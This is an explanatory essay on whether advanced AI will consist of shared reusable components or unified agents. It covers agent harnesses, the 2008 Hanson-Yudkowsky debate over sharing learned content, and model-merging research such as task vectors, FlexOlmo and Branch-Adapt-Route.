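# Will Advanced AI Be Built from Shared Components or Consolidate into Unified Agents?

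## What the two forecasts say

Most forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are about when machines will match people at some or all tasks, but forecasters also disagree about what form advanced AI will take. Some expect advanced abilities to arrive as reusable parts that people and AI systems can combine in many ways, much as engineers combine chips, motors and software libraries. Others expect these abilities to consolidate into unified systems that each do everything. Both sides can cite features of current products as evidence, so it helps to look first at what one of these products contains.

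### What an AI product consists of

The central part is a general model, often called a foundation model, which is a large neural network that a company trains once on very broad data and then uses for many tasks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers in that chain that training sets. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them gradually to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones (for a language model, mostly the next fragment of a text). Whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming is stored in the weights, without anyone having sorted it by subject. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open AI models, describes the model as the part that turns text into more text. On its own, it has no memory between calls and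 stops after one answer.

Developers adapt a general model to a job in two main ways. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on examples from the job. Prompting puts instructions, examples or documents into the model's input and leaves the weights alone. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) surveys both. Prompting takes little compute, and prompts are easy to carry over to new tasks. Full fine-tuning is more flexible, but it takes much more compute and risks catastrophic forgetting, where training on a new task damages older abilities. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning, updates less than 1% of the weights and, according to the survey, typically matches full fine-tuning in quality.

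Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "harness" for the system around a model that lets it act as an agent. The harness handles inputs, directs tool calls and delivers results. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, and people often describe it as a model plus a harness. Tools are whatever the agent can call on, such as a search engine, a code interpreter, a database or another neural network. Memory is stored information that the harness retrieves and adds to the model's input. A skill is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with code, that the agent loads when a task needs it.

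Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, writes this structure as a tuple, (π, M, T, V, E), where π is the policy (the model with its weights), M is the memory, T is the set of tools, V is a set of verifiers that check proposed actions, and E is the environment in which the actions take effect. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The harness collects an observation from the environment, here the error message, and retrieves any relevant memory, such as a note on how the project runs its tests. The model uses these to propose an action, such as an edit to one file. The verifiers check that the file exists and that the agent has permission to change it. The harness then makes the edit, which changes both the environment and the memory, and the loop begins again. Only π has to be a large neural network, and everything else can be ordinary software that programmers write,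 inspect and replace.

These parts connect through interfaces. An interface is the agreed form in which one component passes information or requests to another. A component is a separately made part of an AI system that people can reuse in other systems. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives a simple example of an interface, `execute(name, input) → string`. The harness sends the name of a tool and some input, and gets text back. The request could go to a server, a phone or a game emulator without any change to the harness. Anthropic's engineers first put the harness, the session log and the workspace for running code in a single container, which is a sealed-off software environment. When a container failed, they lost the session. After they separated the three parts, a failed part could restart on its own. Sessions also stopped waiting for workspaces they did not yet need, and the median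 delay before the first output fell by roughly 60%.

Larger products run several agents under an orchestrator, the agent or program that divides a task among other agents and combines their results. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a coding product in which a lead agent assigns research, debugging and building to other agents that work in parallel. Even a plain chat window can use more than one model. According to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, separate classifiers screen requests to the Fable 5 model for possible misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and when one triggers, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average.

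### The forecasts in a sentence each

The component forecast: advanced AI capabilities will come mainly from separately made parts, which people and AI agents recombine to suit each task.

The unified forecast is that advanced AI capabilities will come mainly from systems that developers train and provide as a whole, so nobody can take one ability out and use it elsewhere.

"Mainly" carries a lot of weight in both. A believer in components can accept that very large general models will exist, and a believer in unified systems can accept that those systems will use calculators. Eric Drexler, an engineer who proposed in 2019 that general intelligence could take the form of many bounded AI services, has since restated the component forecast for the age of language models. Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, expects "an ecosystem in which generality itself is a specialized role".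 Large models stay in this picture. They hold the context, do the high-level reasoning and coordinate, while smaller models, which cardiologists or materials scientists might build for themselves, supply the depth. (In a more radical variant, patchwork AGI, human-level general ability first appears in a network of agents none of which has it alone.)

Drexler also grants the main fact on the other side, that training one model on everything at once has proved unexpectedly powerful. This is still the normal practice. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026), which tries to change it, notes that developers typically train, fine-tune and serve a large language model as one entity. So the component forecast is already a fair description of the software around the model, but it predicts a change in how the model itself is built.

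### Four questions inside two words

People use "modular" and "unified" to describe at least four different things, and they can easily argue about one of these and then draw a conclusion about another.

- Training: do developers train the abilities separately or jointly?
- Assembly: does the running system consist of parts that someone could exchange?
- Goals: does one set of goals steer the whole?
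- Ownership: does one person or organisation control it?

In joint training, a single overall measure of error shapes all the weights at once, so every stage of the computation comes to depend on the quirks of the stages before it. Software engineers dislike this dependence, which *Beyond Monolithic Models* (Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) calls entanglement. Changing how the model represents names also changes the inputs to later stages, which can disrupt decisions that seem unrelated to names. An engineer who wants to remove the part that does arithmetic may find no such part, because nothing in the training required one.

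A jointly trained model can still be one exchangeable part of a larger system. Schuler and colleagues distinguish modularity, where designers split the work into steps, from composability, where people can safely recombine the pieces because explicit contracts govern what passes between them. They imagine a company assistant that drafts tickets and triggers workflows under rules about access and approval. If the rules are scattered through the prompts, the assistant has distinct steps, but nobody can easily tell what a new approval rule will break. If the rules are in a versioned file and the software checks them at each boundary, engineers can change a rule, or replace the model behind the boundary, and retest only the parts affected by the change. The example illustrates a proposal, and Schuler and colleagues leave the practical tooling as an open problem. Among current products, Hugging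 Face lists Claude Code and Codex as tightly coupled to their makers' own models, whereas Antigravity CLI and Hermes Agent let the user plug in any model.

Here, a system's goals are the outcomes its actions tend to bring about, whether they come from a prompt, from training or from the way its parts fit together. A system built from exchangeable parts can still have a single goal. Drexler points out that a model specialised in orchestration could direct enormous AI resources while having minimal capabilities of its own. It is harder to say exactly when a system of many parts acts as one agent. A single set of weights can also serve conflicting goals, as when two law firms on opposite sides of a case use the same general model.

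The law firms also illustrate the difference between goals and ownership. Their goals conflict, yet one company may own the model they both use and be able to alter it or withdraw it from both. The Fable 5 arrangement has several models and one owner. Manufacturing often combines one goal with many owners, as when an aircraft maker pursues a single design with parts from hundreds of firms it does not control.

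The two forecasts are only about how AI will be trained and assembled, but much of what people hope or fear from them is about what goals AI will have and who will own it. Even if future AI consists of specialised, replaceable parts, those parts could still serve a single goal, and a few organisations could still control them.

### What counts as a reusable component

"Component" needs a test, or else the component forecast comes true by definition (every program has parts). A part of an AI system counts as a reusable component if it meets three conditions:

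1. Someone can make it separately from the rest.
2. Someone can swap it for another without rebuilding the rest.
3. People who did not make it can use it.

A retriever, which is a small model that finds relevant documents, passes easily. Jiang and colleagues call such tools agent-agnostic because developers train them without a particular agent in mind, and any agent can then use them. They contrast these with tools trained on the outputs of one fixed agent, such as a search helper that is rewarded when that agent answers correctly. The helper meets the swap condition, because its owner can upgrade it without retraining the agent. It is less certain that outsiders could use it. A helper trained around one model might work badly with another, and developers would have to test it with the other model to find out.

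Some parts are easier to swap than others. According to Hugging Face, the makers of products like Claude Code and Codex designed and optimised the harness and the model together, and two products with the same model can feel completely different to use. Switching to another model will probably require rewriting prompts and adjusting tool descriptions. That seems compatible with the condition as long as it takes much less work than rebuilding the product. There is no sharp line, but a part isn't really a component if replacing it takes nearly as much work as building a new system.

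Whether something counts as a shared component also depends on the scale at which one looks. A general model as a whole often meets all three conditions, because one company trains it, a customer can replace it with a rival's, and many unrelated people use it. The parts inside it may meet none of them. Jiang and colleagues even describe agents that developers train to use tools, then freeze and redeploy as tools for other agents. Either forecast therefore allows for components. The forecasters disagree about how small the exchangeable parts will get, and how much of a system's ability will come from many such parts rather than from one very large central part.

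### Five hard cases

A mixture of experts is a network with several parallel sub-networks, the "experts", and a router that chooses which of them process each token, or fragment of text. The design looks modular, and Wang and colleagues tested whether the experts could work apart from the whole. They trained models with 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, 8 of which were active for any one token. For each subject area in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, they kept the experts most relevant to that subject and deleted the others. An ordinary mixture of experts lost about 10 percentage points when they kept a quarter of the experts, and about 15 when they kept an eighth, probably because experts in ordinary models specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation, which every subject needs.

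Their own model, EMO, has the same architecture but a different training rule. For each document, the router averages its scores over all the tokens to choose a pool of experts, and every token in the document has to use experts from that pool. Since a document usually keeps to one topic, groups of experts come to specialise by topic without anyone labelling the topics. Wang and colleagues also varied the pool size at random for each document, because a model trained with one fixed size worked poorly at any other. EMO lost only about 1 point when it kept a quarter of its experts and about 3 when it kept an eighth. The training rule probably made the full model slightly worse overall. With all its experts, EMO beat the ordinary model slightly on MMLU but trailed it by 0.8 to 1.9 points on the other four sets of tests.

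So designers can train separability into a network, at least at this size (14 billion weights, with about 1 billion active at a time, far below the leading models). EMO still falls short of the full definition because its groups of experts, though they can be taken out and used, were not made separately but in a single training run. Other researchers have trained experts separately on preset domains, then merged them. Wang and colleagues object that fixed domains restrict what the model can learn and limit its overall performance.

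A thousand copies of one model, each with a different prompt, are interchangeable only in the sense that the underlying models are identical. All their abilities come from the same joint training. Only the prompts differ, and different people can write, replace and borrow them, so the reusable components are the prompts and the model as a whole. Whether the copies share a goal depends mostly on their prompts. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal system with proving that these equations can develop a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* puts the number of agents at 10,000, all running on one unreleased OpenAI model and working on the same problem.

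Copies with unrelated tasks would have no such common aim, though they might still behave alike. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports on an experiment in which 1,000 agents chose between two meaningless options and converged, even though they had no reward for agreeing. Agreeing on an arbitrary label is very different from sharing a goal, but it is a reason not to treat the agents' opinions as independent.

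A general model with a set of tools is the most common of the five arrangements, and both forecasters can claim it proves them right. Drexler cites Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. The tools and databases are plainly components. The language model is one too if a rival's model could replace it. To compare how much the tools and the model contribute, one could remove the tools and measure the loss in performance, then restore them, substitute a weaker model and measure again. A large loss in the first trial and a small one in the second would favour the component forecast.

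The answer can also change from one model to the next. Anthropic's engineers had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in, so they added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this problem, and Anthropic wrote that the resets "had become dead weight". A newer model had made an outside part redundant, as the unified forecast would predict. This is a single example, though, and the resets were a workaround for a weakness in the model, so a database of protein structures would not become redundant for the same reason.

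A hospital could build a pipeline from rival companies' models, using one company's speech recogniser to transcribe consultations, a second company's general model to draft letters and a third company's model to check the doses. The companies trained their models separately, and the hospital can replace any of them as long as plain text passes between the stages, so all three conditions hold. The hospital's goal alone steers the pipeline, even though the suppliers compete with each other and any of them could change its terms. This is about as modular as AI gets, but the general model could itself be a thoroughly unified system.

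Drexler cites the human brain as a precedent for orchestration because its higher centres coordinate specialised sensory and motor areas. The brain seems to be fair evidence for a division of labour, but it is not evidence for reusable components, because its regions develop together in one body and cannot be replaced with better ones or used by anyone else. Drexler's other precedents, computers with specialised processors and manufacturers with supply chains, meet the three conditions and support the component forecast better.

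| Case | Training | Exchangeable parts? | One set of goals? | One owner? | Reusable components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts trained as a whole | Joint | No (EMO: groups come out, but from one training run) | Yes, within any one task | Usually | None inside the model |
| A thousand copies with different prompts | Joint | Only the prompts, and the model as a whole | Depends on the prompts | Usually | The prompts and the whole model |
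| General model with a folder of tools | Joint for the model, separate for the tools | Yes | Usually the user's | Often several | The tools, and often the model |
| Pipeline of rival companies' models | Separate | Yes | Yes, the assembler's | No | Every stage |
| Human brain | Joint | No | Mostly | Yes, the person | None |

Human capability and the frontier gap both depend on which forecast is more accurate. Human capability here means how much more people will be able to do, and whether they will do it by combining parts themselves or by handing whole tasks to a system that needs little from them. The frontier gap is the difference in capability between the best AI system and its nearest rivals, measured in points on a common scale or in months. It might shrink if leading developers can all use the same parts, but last or grow if each improvement stays inside the system that produced it.

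## The 2008 dispute over whether AI projects would share what their systems learn

In late 2008 the bloggers Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length about whether improvements in AI would spread or stay inside the system that produced them. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had spent nine years as an AI researcher. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that hoped to build an AI smarter than people and safe for them. According to LessWrong's guide to the exchange, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, most of it took place on the blog Overcoming Bias, and the two debated again live in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital.

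"Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself so fast that within weeks or hours it far outstrips everything else. Hanson agreed that AI could make the world economy grow much faster, but doubted that the growth would happen in one place. Where it happened would depend largely on how easily AI projects could share learned content, meaning what a system has acquired through training or experience rather than its design. The two men called this cognitive content. If sharing it was easy, each project would gain from the others' work; otherwise, gains would compound wherever they first arose.

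### Hanson's argument that sharers win

Hanson's *Shared AI Wins* (2008) is a short blog post, and its argument has roughly these steps:

1. New technologies start out in many incompatible styles and then converge on standards.
2. Standards let separate groups pool their improvements.
3. Intelligence takes a great deal of content as well as a good design.
4. So groups that share will accumulate content faster, and loners who start from scratch will rarely beat them.

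The evidence for convergence comes from the history of technology, in which steam-powered cars and pneumatic tube mail were once serious options. As people build and use a technology, they learn what works, popular approaches benefit from having more users, and anyone who sticks with an unusual standard tends to be marginalized. Hanson thought AI looked so varied in 2008 because visionaries were designing it, and visionaries always disagree. Makers of commercial software try much harder to be compatible.

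The premise about content matters most, because a design good enough to learn everything quickly by itself would gain little from anyone else. Hanson defined content very broadly in the comments under his post, as anything within an architecture that helps it focus attention well. He argued that a baby receives raw data but also inherits expectations about which patterns to look for, and that adults then direct its attention and tell it things. An AI, in his view, would similarly have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". In 2011 Hanson acknowledged that he would call a million small pieces of mental machinery "content" where Yudkowsky might call them "architecture", so they disagreed partly about how to distinguish the two.

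### Why he pointed to Cyc

Cyc is a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge. Its staff write statements in a formal logical language, and a program called an inference engine chains them together to reach conclusions. If they enter a classification of 10,000 groups of living things and one rule that two groups share no members unless one is known to contain the other, Cyc can infer that no mouse is a moose without anyone entering that fact.

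Hanson found this promising for two reasons. The first came from Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, who had earlier written Eurisko, a program that modified itself. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. But its progress petered out, and Lenat concluded that it knew too little, since the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. The second reason was that Lenat intended Cyc to be shared. In a 1993 passage that Hanson quoted, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha called it "a shared information resource, which many programs can usefully draw upon". Cyc's knowledge would have been a reusable component. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import that knowledge and translate it into their own formats if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed.

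Lenat (1995) wrote that Cyc was nearing the point where it could support language understanding and machine learning, and that he had very high hopes for both over the next ten years. The same article shows how laborious the work was. Everyday assertions turned out to hold only by default, and some were wrong in a setting like heart surgery, so each assertion needed a context that stated its assumptions.

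### Yudkowsky's argument that projects go it alone

Hanson's post was a reply to Yudkowsky's *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (2008), which argues in the opposite direction:

1. AI systems with different designs form their concepts in incompatible inner codes.
2. Learning something again from raw data costs less than importing what another system has learned.
3. So AI projects will not form an economy that trades learned content, and improvements to their code will mostly stay at home too.
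4. So self-improvement compounds inside one system, and a single project can pull ahead alone.

Yudkowsky illustrated the inner codes with two AIs that see an apple for the first time. Each forms a concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept. Because they formed their concepts independently, their thoughts are in effect written in different languages, even if both run the same source code. They could match up one concept by looking at the same apple at the same moment, and slowly build a common vocabulary this way. Differences in design would make this much harder. Yudkowsky had seen many designs at conferences on general AI and found it very hard to imagine any two of them trading thoughts directly.

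The claim about relearning was based on the practice of the time. Someone writing a chess program in 2008 could get a database of past games but couldn't buy a ready-made understanding of chess. Yudkowsky also expected projects to share data and let each system do its own learning more often as cheaper computing made this easier.

Yudkowsky allowed some exceptions. Developers might deliberately build AIs to trade within their "code-clade", a family of systems that share the same code. Superintelligent systems could probably overcome translation problems in the long run. Major general-purpose insights would also be easier to sell than learned content, though he observed that only a few algorithms ever caught on widely.

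In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky compared AI projects to species, which share genes only among their own members. He said AI projects sometimes imported published software libraries, but a project that wrote everything else itself was at far less of a disadvantage than a country that cut itself off from world trade. Hanson partly agreed about biology, and thought early humans displaced their rivals so completely partly because other species could neither copy them nor trade with them. But he denied that a mature AI industry would be this isolated. He compared it to the car industry, where an early inventor could ignore roads and filling stations but later car makers had to fit in with everything around them, including suppliers and repair shops.

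Yudkowsky and Hanson could both be right about the period each had in mind. Yudkowsky expected the decisive AI to be a prototype from a single research project, in which case standards would arrive too late to matter. Hanson expected powerful AI to come out of a large industry that already had standards.

### What failed with Cyc and what didn't

Yudkowsky called most of Cyc's knowledge fake. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as well as before. He thought Cyc would still understand some simple mathematics but lose the rest, because its symbols had only seemed meaningful to the people reading them. Hanson replied that the same substitution would wreck a person's ability to hold a conversation. That is a fair objection to the test, but a person who had lost the word "apple"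 could still pick one out and eat it, and Cyc has no comparable ability.

The dispute over Cyc's prospects, at least, is mostly settled. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 retrospective on the forum LessWrong, scored both men's predictions and found Yudkowsky obviously right about Cyc. The most advanced AI systems do not need Cyc's knowledge, and language models far surpass its abilities. Hanson had already retreated a little by 2011, when he wrote that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format.

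A more specific prediction of Hanson's did worse. In 2008 he commented that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Commenting on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), Zack_M_Davis pointed out that large language models seem to falsify this. They also seemed to count against Hanson's remark that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design.

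Whether they do depends on what "raw" means. Text from the internet is raw in that nobody has sorted it into logical statements, but it also records what people have discovered and how they explain it to each other. A model trained on it therefore inherits human content on an enormous scale, as Hanson said any capable AI would have to. He was wrong about the method, since people did not need to write the knowledge out by hand in a structured form. His premises about convergence and pooling never depended on Cyc's format, so its failure does not refute them. Yudkowsky also deserves some credit, because in 2011 he described an AI that would take in huge amounts of information from the internet, though only after a few key insights had produced a system able to understand it.

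The best evidence against the need for human content is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took it as a sign that centuries of accumulated skill were worth very little. Hanson thought it was weak evidence, because his view had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. The retrospective gives Yudkowsky some credit for AlphaGo Zero but adds that DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II had to start from human data, and that developers train models like GPT-4 on a large fraction of everything people have written. Go also has exact rules, so a program can play itself millions of times with a clear winner each time. Hanson's premise seems well supported for general-purpose systems, although that support would weaken if they came to learn mostly from their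 own practice.

### Why readers scored the same premise in opposite ways

The retrospective calls Hanson the clear winner on whether AI projects would trade learned content. AI developers had settled on neural networks, and largely on one kind, the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models. They also routinely reused each other's trained networks. They applied the internal representations of BERT, an early language model, or of networks trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, to new tasks. They adapted language models to handle images without great difficulty. They could even average the weights of two differently fine-tuned versions of an image generator and get a sensible blend. The retrospective also sides with Hanson on sharing algorithms, because a real improvement to the transformer would help with speech, text and images.

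Several commenters were surprised by this verdict. One said that exchanging knowledge between two language models seemed nearly impossible. Developers could train one model on the other's outputs, the commenter said, but giving it access to the other's internal representations would not improve its own. Another thought that developers mostly retrained their systems from scratch, which Yudkowsky's view would predict and Hanson's would not.

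Another commenter proposed a sharper test, in which developers would train one model on text that mentions fact X but never fact Y, train a second on text that mentions Y but never X, and then try to combine them into a model that could recall both facts. The commenter doubted that this would be easy. Someone asked in reply whether developers could combine an English-only model with a Japanese-only one to get a translator, using less than 1% of the computing that went into training the pair. The commenters were guessing at the results of such experiments, and they disagreed about what to expect.

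The two camps mostly measured different kinds of sharing. The retrospective counted what human developers share with one another, and concedes that AIs themselves were not trading anything. By that standard sharing is common, since published designs, datasets and openly released models circulate widely. The critics counted direct exchange between models that had learned separately, which was rare. Yudkowsky's wording supports both readings. He had asked whether there was any standard store of learned content that a programmer could buy ready-made and plug into a new system, and a downloadable network like BERT comes very close to this. But he had also said that minds that learn separately end up with incompatible internal codes, and that claim has proved much more accurate.

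Weight averaging is weaker evidence for Hanson than it first appears. A commenter who defended it acknowledged that it works only if the models share a starting point and the early part of their training. Such models are close relatives, so they fall under Yudkowsky's exception for a code-clade. In terms of his 2011 comparison, they belong to the same species. (Experiments on merging models have since explored how far this can stretch.)

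Convergence happened, as Hanson predicted, but it helped sharing less than he expected. Two transformers with the same design can still represent what they have learned in different forms, like the two AIs looking at an apple. Much of the sharing avoided this problem by using text. One commenter mentioned hobbyists who were improving versions of LLaMA, Meta's openly released model, by training them on text written by GPT-4. This is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, and it doesn't require anyone to match the two models' inner codes. It is hard to say which side distillation favours, because the second model does its own learning, as Yudkowsky expected, but it learns from material that another model has already processed.

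His premise that relearning is cheaper than importing turned out to depend on the organization. The largest developers usually train new models from scratch, but for a hospital or a small software firm, training a general model would cost vastly more than downloading or renting one. Yudkowsky had reasoned that cheap computing would let everyone do their own learning. But developers responded to cheaper computing by training much larger models, which made relearning too expensive for most users. According to the retrospective, the computing used in training runs doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020.

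Another possible reason why separately trained language models rarely exchange what they have learned is that they would gain little from it. One commenter suggested that most of them have already learned the same things, because their developers train them on very similar collections of text. If so, the rarity of exchanges would be weak evidence of barriers to them. A better test would use models that have learned very different things, such as those that hospitals or chemical companies might train on private records.

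A reviewer of the retrospective wrote that if people still seriously dispute how a prediction turned out after the time for checking it has passed, it may have been astrology. This seems a little harsh, since the prediction about Cyc and ordinary writing was clear enough to be proved wrong. But neither man specified what would count as trading content, who had to do the trading, or how easy it had to be.

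### Whether one project can pull ahead alone

Even if Yudkowsky was right about inner codes, his conclusion doesn't follow from that alone. If rival developers can all train similar designs on similar text, their systems will learn much the same things without any exchange, and no developer will get far ahead merely because the others can't read its weights. A project could also refuse to release what its system had learned, even if that content were perfectly portable.

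When Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed secrecy in 2011, Yudkowsky joked that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. More seriously, he said he knew of no industry in which a group of firms traded discoveries only with each other. Hanson answered that firms constantly leak secrets without meaning to. A company that sets up in Silicon Valley accepts that departing employees will take its secrets to competitors, because it also gains from its competitors' leaks. Yudkowsky countered that the US National Security Agency spends money on keeping secrets and succeeds.

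The question came up again in 2022, in the discussion under Jotto999's post. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, thought Yudkowsky had done unusually well in expecting general methods to beat engineering for each separate domain. But he thought a tiny group taking over the world looked even less plausible than it had in 2008, because AI projects now cost billions of dollars, many laboratories had roughly equally good approaches, and nobody had gone far beyond the basic formula. Another participant, habryka, replied that teams of about ten often outdo far larger ones in software, and that OpenAI had recently done something similar to its bigger rivals. Ten months later, Zack_M_Davis counted about 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka agreed that this was evidence against the small-team view and said he had moved away from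 it over the past year, though he still expected many small groups to stay within about twelve months of the leaders.

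## Moving abilities from one trained model to another

Since the 2008 debate, researchers have run many experiments on whether one neural network can acquire what another has learned separately. Some methods work only if the models derive from the same weights, while others require only samples of one model's output.

### Adding weight differences

Subtracting a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version, number by number, gives a list of everything the fine-tuning changed. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called this list a task vector. Adding the list to the base recreates the fine-tuned model, and adding several lists at once produces a merged model without any further training. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives the general formula, which in simpler notation is:

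merged = base + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − base)

θᵢ stands for the weights of the model fine-tuned on task i, and λᵢ sets how strongly to apply that model's changes. Suppose one weight is 0.30 in the base model, 0.34 after training on satellite photographs and 0.29 after training on traffic signs. If both λs are 1, the merged weight is 0.30 + 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.33.

Ilharco and colleagues tried this with image classifiers on eight tasks. Merging two task vectors kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialist models, and the best merger of all eight kept 91.2%. They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

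They also tested whether other people's models could improve their own. They found 427 compatible fine-tuned models on Hugging Face's public site and added the most useful task vectors to their own models for four language tasks. Average performance rose by only 0.5 points, but the people who made the public models had no idea that anyone would use them this way.

All of these experiments combined models with the same starting weights. This matters because networks trained from different random starts could easily learn the same features in a different order. For example, a tiny image network might have one inner unit that responds to wheels and a second that responds to fur, while another network has the same two units in the opposite order. Both networks work because their later layers adjusted to the order during training. But averaging their weights gives two units that each respond partly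 to wheels and partly to fur, and a task vector that sharpens fur detection in the first network would alter wheel detection in the second. Models fine-tuned from one base mostly keep its order, so the unit in each position responds to roughly the same thing in all of them.

Models that share a starting point can still merge poorly if training moves them too far apart. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors combined less well when they had fine-tuned the models in larger steps. However, *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) reports that merging four specialist search models worked better than fine-tuning one model on all the data, with about the same training compute. The task was narrow, since the models only had to find relevant documents.

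### Joining separately trained experts with a router

A merged model has to fit every task into one set of weights. A mixture of experts can instead keep the specialists' weights apart and combine their outputs:

output = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x)

In this formula, x is the list of numbers that represents a token at some layer, Eᵢ(x) is expert i's output, and gᵢ(x) is the share the router gives that expert. If the router gives a mathematics expert 0.7 and a general expert 0.3, the layer passes on 0.7 times the first output plus 0.3 times the second. The sum helps only if later layers can use both outputs. Joint training normally ensures this, so separately trained experts need another way to stay compatible.

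In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) first trained a public model with 7 billion weights to serve as a frozen shared base. Under their method, each owner of private data takes a copy and builds a small mixture of two experts, both of which start as copies of the public model's feed-forward layers (the layers that process each token on its own). The owner trains only one expert and its part of the router. The other expert stays frozen, as do the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. The new expert therefore learns to take input from the public model's layers and produce output they can use. Because every owner trains with the same frozen layers, experts trained separately can work together when they are combined.

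The router is also assembled from parts, one from each expert. Each part is a list of numbers that initially summarises sample documents from the expert owner's data, and the router scores the expert by comparing this list with the incoming token. During training, the router chooses only between the new expert and the public one, so Shi and colleagues subtract a little from each new expert's score to keep it from being chosen too easily once there are many experts.

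Shi and colleagues tested the method on seven sets of text that stood in for private data, including news, code, academic papers and Reddit posts. The combined model had 37 billion weights, with 20 billion active at a time. Its average score across 31 tasks was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model. That was about 10% higher than the 47.6 reached by the best earlier merging method they tried, which averages the predictions of whole models. They report an average gain of 41% over the public model, but a rise from 42.4 to 52.4 is about 24%, so they must have calculated the 41% in some other way.

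In a smaller trial with four experts, separate training was competitive with joint training for the same amount of computing, but less effective for the same data. FlexOlmo scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts, trained jointly, scored 46.3 with the same computing, which was enough to get through only half the data, and 51.5 with about twice the computing, which covered all of it. The training that used the frozen model as a reference was also essential. Without it, the combined system scored only 38.8, little better than the public model's 36.9.

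Removing an expert requires no retraining, only deleting its layers and its line in the router. The remaining experts still work. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but performed about the same on unrelated tasks. Deleting an expert also removes the influence of its owner's text, because no other part of the model trained on that text. Removing that influence from a jointly trained model would be very hard.

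Even if owners never share their data, the weights trained on it might reveal some of it. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest. FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert produced near copies of 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a model that had not been trained on them. Shi and colleagues recommend extra privacy protection during training for owners of sensitive data, and a hospital would probably need it.

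### A Danish project that reused the design

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its models openly, made FlexOlmo. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes how Danish Foundation Models, a project to build open language models for Danish, adopted the design. Danish hospitals, universities and public bodies hold text that would improve such models, but often can't share it.

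Each FlexOlmo expert is about the size of a whole model, so a system with many contributors would be too large for the project partners' computers. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark and the dictionary company Ordbogen therefore replaced most of the full-size experts with low-rank adapters, the small add-ons that LoRA fine-tuning produces. In *FlexMoRE* (2026), each adapter has a full-size expert as its base, usually the public one. When the router picks the adapter, the system also runs the base and applies the adapter's correction.

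In its best configuration, this version outperformed full-size experts while using less than a third of the weights. Adapters for reasoning had to be larger than adapters for factual knowledge. Ai2 took no part in the research, so this is a case of outsiders reusing and improving a modular design. The wider plan, not yet achieved, is for users to download only the modules for the languages and subjects they need and run the combination on their own machines.

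### BAR and the price of training abilities apart

FlexOlmo's experts mostly added knowledge. Chat models also go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions, reason at length, call tools and refuse dangerous requests. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to post-training with a method called Branch-Adapt-Route (BAR).

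They began with a finished chat model of 7 billion weights and kept a frozen copy of its feed-forward layers as the anchor, the expert that preserves the old abilities. They then trained four new experts, each paired with the anchor. The mathematics and code experts went through three stages: mid-training on a large body of specialist text, fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. The tool-use and safety experts were only fine-tuned.

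Freezing everything except the new expert, as FlexOlmo does, no longer worked. A model that learns to call tools has to handle new special tokens, and the tool-use expert scored only 20.3 on tool use when the layers that read and write tokens were frozen. It scored 46.4 when those layers could change. Reinforcement learning also required changes to the attention layers. BAR therefore unfreezes more of the shared layers at each stage and averages the resulting versions when it combines the experts. It then trains only the router, on 5% of the fine-tuning data.

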